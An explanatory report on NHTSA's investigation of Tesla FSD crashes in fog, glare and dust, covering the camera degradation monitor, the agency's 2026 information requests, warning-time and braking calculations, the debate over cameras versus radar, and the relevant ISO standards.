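NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which covered about 2.4 million cars and four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. At that stage, the agency described the problem broadly as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility.

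On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and narrowed its focus to the camera degradation monitor. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The estimate counts all cars equipped with FSD, whether or not they are known to have a fault. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents.

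The public documents mix allegations, observations and Tesla's own estimates:

| Statement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor fails to detect impaired vision and to warn appropriately | NHTSA | Alleged defect, under investigation |
| In the crashes reviewed, the monitor did not detect the conditions, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash | NHTSA | Preliminary finding from crash data |
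| In additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | NHTSA | Preliminary finding from Tesla's responses |
| An updated monitor may have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla | Company analysis, details not public |
| Tesla may have under-reported crashes | NHTSA | Concern based on gaps in Tesla's data |

News reports have presented NHTSA's concerns as findings. For example, Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* states that NHTSA found that the monitor fails to warn drivers, whereas NHTSA wrote that the incident data "raise concerns" about this.

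If the preliminary findings are right, the perception system in the additional crashes missed a vehicle and the monitor did not warn the driver in time. But nine crashes can't show how often the monitor fails, because there is no crash report when a timely warning prevents a crash, or when the monitor stays silent in fog and no crash follows.

Tesla's estimate that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes is also weak evidence that it fixes the problem. Even if the update would have prevented all three, the other six would still have happened. Tesla began developing it on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

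### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the speed of the monitor. For each condition in which FSD hands control to the driver, Tesla has to state the time between:

- the moment an obscurity first comes into view and the moment the system recognises it;
- recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
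- first detection and any alert to the driver;
- the alert and disengagement.

NHTSA also asks how the system identifies the obscurity, and mentions "confidence scores" and "sensor status monitoring" as possible answers. It requests the confidence value that triggers each alert. These questions don't establish whether Tesla's monitor uses an object detector's confidence scores, some other measure, or both.

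For two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", the agency wants the alarm threshold and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed conditions and cases where the monitor correctly gave no alarm. It also wants the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or dust. From the alarm counts, investigators could calculate the share of impaired views that the monitor catches and the share of its alarms that are false, which the crash reports can't show. Both shares would still depend on how closely Tesla's test data resemble ordinary driving.

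NHTSA also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and about any effect on missed detections. If such a change raised an alarm threshold, it could have made the warnings later or rarer. There is no public evidence that this happened.

In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent alert works only if the driver looks at the screen. The agency wants to see the studies behind the decision.

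NHTSA's earlier letter, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), raised the more basic concern that drivers in the first four crashes may not have known they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain, that is, for deciding whether conditions were suitable for FSD. A driver can see that it's foggy but has to rely on the car to report how well its cameras are working.

Much of what Tesla told NHTSA may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep marked parts of its first response confidential permanently, on the grounds that they would help competitors improve their technology. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), a later response has no public version.

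Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on individual crashes, driver alerts and design changes. The requests on delays and detection distances were still due in August. No recall or closure of the case was known by early December 2026. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which here would mean by September 2027.

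### How much road a warning uses

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who takes three seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking uses 90 metres of road before the car begins to slow. If a stopped vehicle is R metres ahead when the warning sounds, the formula for braking effort from Kaul and colleagues gives the deceleration that the driver then needs:

a = 30² / (2(R − 90))

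| Warning before reaching the vehicle | Distance at the warning | Distance left after takeover | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 240 m | 150 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 6 seconds | 180 m | 90 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | 60 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | 30 m | 15 m/s² |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 0 m | Impact at full speed |

Braking at 7.5 m/s² is close to the limit on a dry road and probably beyond it on a wet one. No ordinary car can brake at 15 m/s². A warning four seconds ahead is therefore too late for the driver to avoid the collision by braking, and an alert "immediately before" a crash leaves almost no time to react.

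A moving vehicle ahead leaves the driver more time. If it travels at 20 metres per second, the gap closes at only 10 metres per second, and a three-second takeover uses 30 metres of it. NHTSA's summaries do not give the lead vehicles' speeds, so the table can't show how early a warning was needed in each crash.

The monitor adds its own delays. Suppose a car enters a fog bank at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with a stopped vehicle 150 metres inside it. Assume for illustration that the system takes one second to recognise the fog and another half second to sound the alert, and that the driver takes three seconds to respond. The car travels 135 metres before it starts braking, and stopping in the remaining 15 would require an impossible deceleration of 30 m/s². To stop in time with braking of 5 m/s², it would have had to enter the fog at no more than about 80 km/h.

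The car could gain time by slowing before the driver responds. If it began braking gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it recognised the fog, the driver would take over at 23 metres per second with 27 metres left. The braking needed would fall to 9.7 m/s², which is still about the most that good tyres can deliver on a dry road. NHTSA asks what braking or steering FSD begins at or before disengagement, since this could matter as much as the timing of the alert.

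Detection range limits even a system that brakes without the driver. If the system first detects a stopped vehicle 80 metres ahead and reacts in 0.3 seconds, it needs to brake at 6.3 m/s² from the same speed to stop in time. The calculation therefore needs the maximum detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, which the agency also requests. If fog shortens the range, the car has to drive more slowly, however good its warnings are.

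The three-second figure is an assumption, since a driver who is watching the road may brake sooner without any warning, and one who trusts the system too much may need longer. NHTSA questions Tesla about 15 public statements, including the company's claim that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Another is a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, with a video of a driver who makes espresso and leans the seat back until the steering wheel is out of reach, a position from which a driver is unlikely to take over in three seconds.

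### Cameras alone or with other sensors

Musk argues for using cameras alone on the grounds that a second sensor can make perception worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he wrote that vision had become so good that radar added more noise than information, and that cameras alone would be safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed, and Electrek's editor replied that it did.

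The worry about noise has some basis. When a radar reports an obstacle and a camera doesn't, the software has to decide which reading to use, and a wrong choice means either a missed object or needless braking. Extra sensors also don't guarantee safety. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe had cameras, radar and a laser scanner.

Tesla could gain a significant cost advantage if cameras prove sufficient, according to The Star's *US agency deepens probe into Tesla self-driving technology* (2026). Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, also uses laser scanners (lidar), which are more expensive. Nearly all other developers of autonomous vehicles add radar and laser sensors to see better in the dark or in poor visibility (Fortune, 2024).

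Radar's physical advantage over cameras is greatest in fog and dust, because radio waves pass through them much better than visible light does. Radar also measures distance and relative speed directly. Lidar supplies its own light, which helps in darkness, but dense fog and dust scatter its beam too. A monitor can also use either sensor to check the cameras, and raise an alarm if the sensor detects a vehicle where the cameras show an empty road. Without a second sensor, the monitor has to infer that the cameras are impaired from the impaired image itself.

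Tesla is addressing glare by changing how it uses the cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company presented "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates degradation from glare, according to NHTSA's summary closing the first phase of the investigation. The agency has since asked Tesla for the test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. Even if the claim is fully justified, Tesla would need separate evidence for fog and dust, because the claim concerns only glare.

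The July letter also revealed that Tesla had given investigators an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception and asks for the messages and tests behind it. The document's contents are not public. Electrek thinks it almost certainly shows that radar catches situations cameras miss, but that is a guess based on the title.

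### Road vehicle standards

ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera facing a low sun may work as designed and still fail to show a stopped car. Manufacturers following the standard identify the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the risk by improving the system or restricting its use, test in known and unfamiliar situations, and keep watching for new problems after release. Patel and Jung designed their comparison of thresholds in clear weather and rain to support this type of analysis.

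ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for machine learning. It asks developers to set safety requirements for the AI component, show that the training and test data suit its intended use, and assemble the evidence into a safety argument. They must also plan for operation, when inputs may differ from the training data. A monitor for impaired cameras can help developers follow both documents, but neither prescribes a sensor, a maximum warning delay or a minimum share of impaired views that the monitor must detect.

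Both ISO documents are voluntary in the United States unless a contract makes them binding. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which don't require compliance with either document. In its July letter, NHTSA relies on federal law and takes some definitions from SAE J3016, an industry vocabulary for driving automation, but doesn't cite an ISO standard. Federal law also requires carmakers to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if they followed both ISO documents. NHTSA therefore doesn't need to prove that Tesla broke a technical standard.
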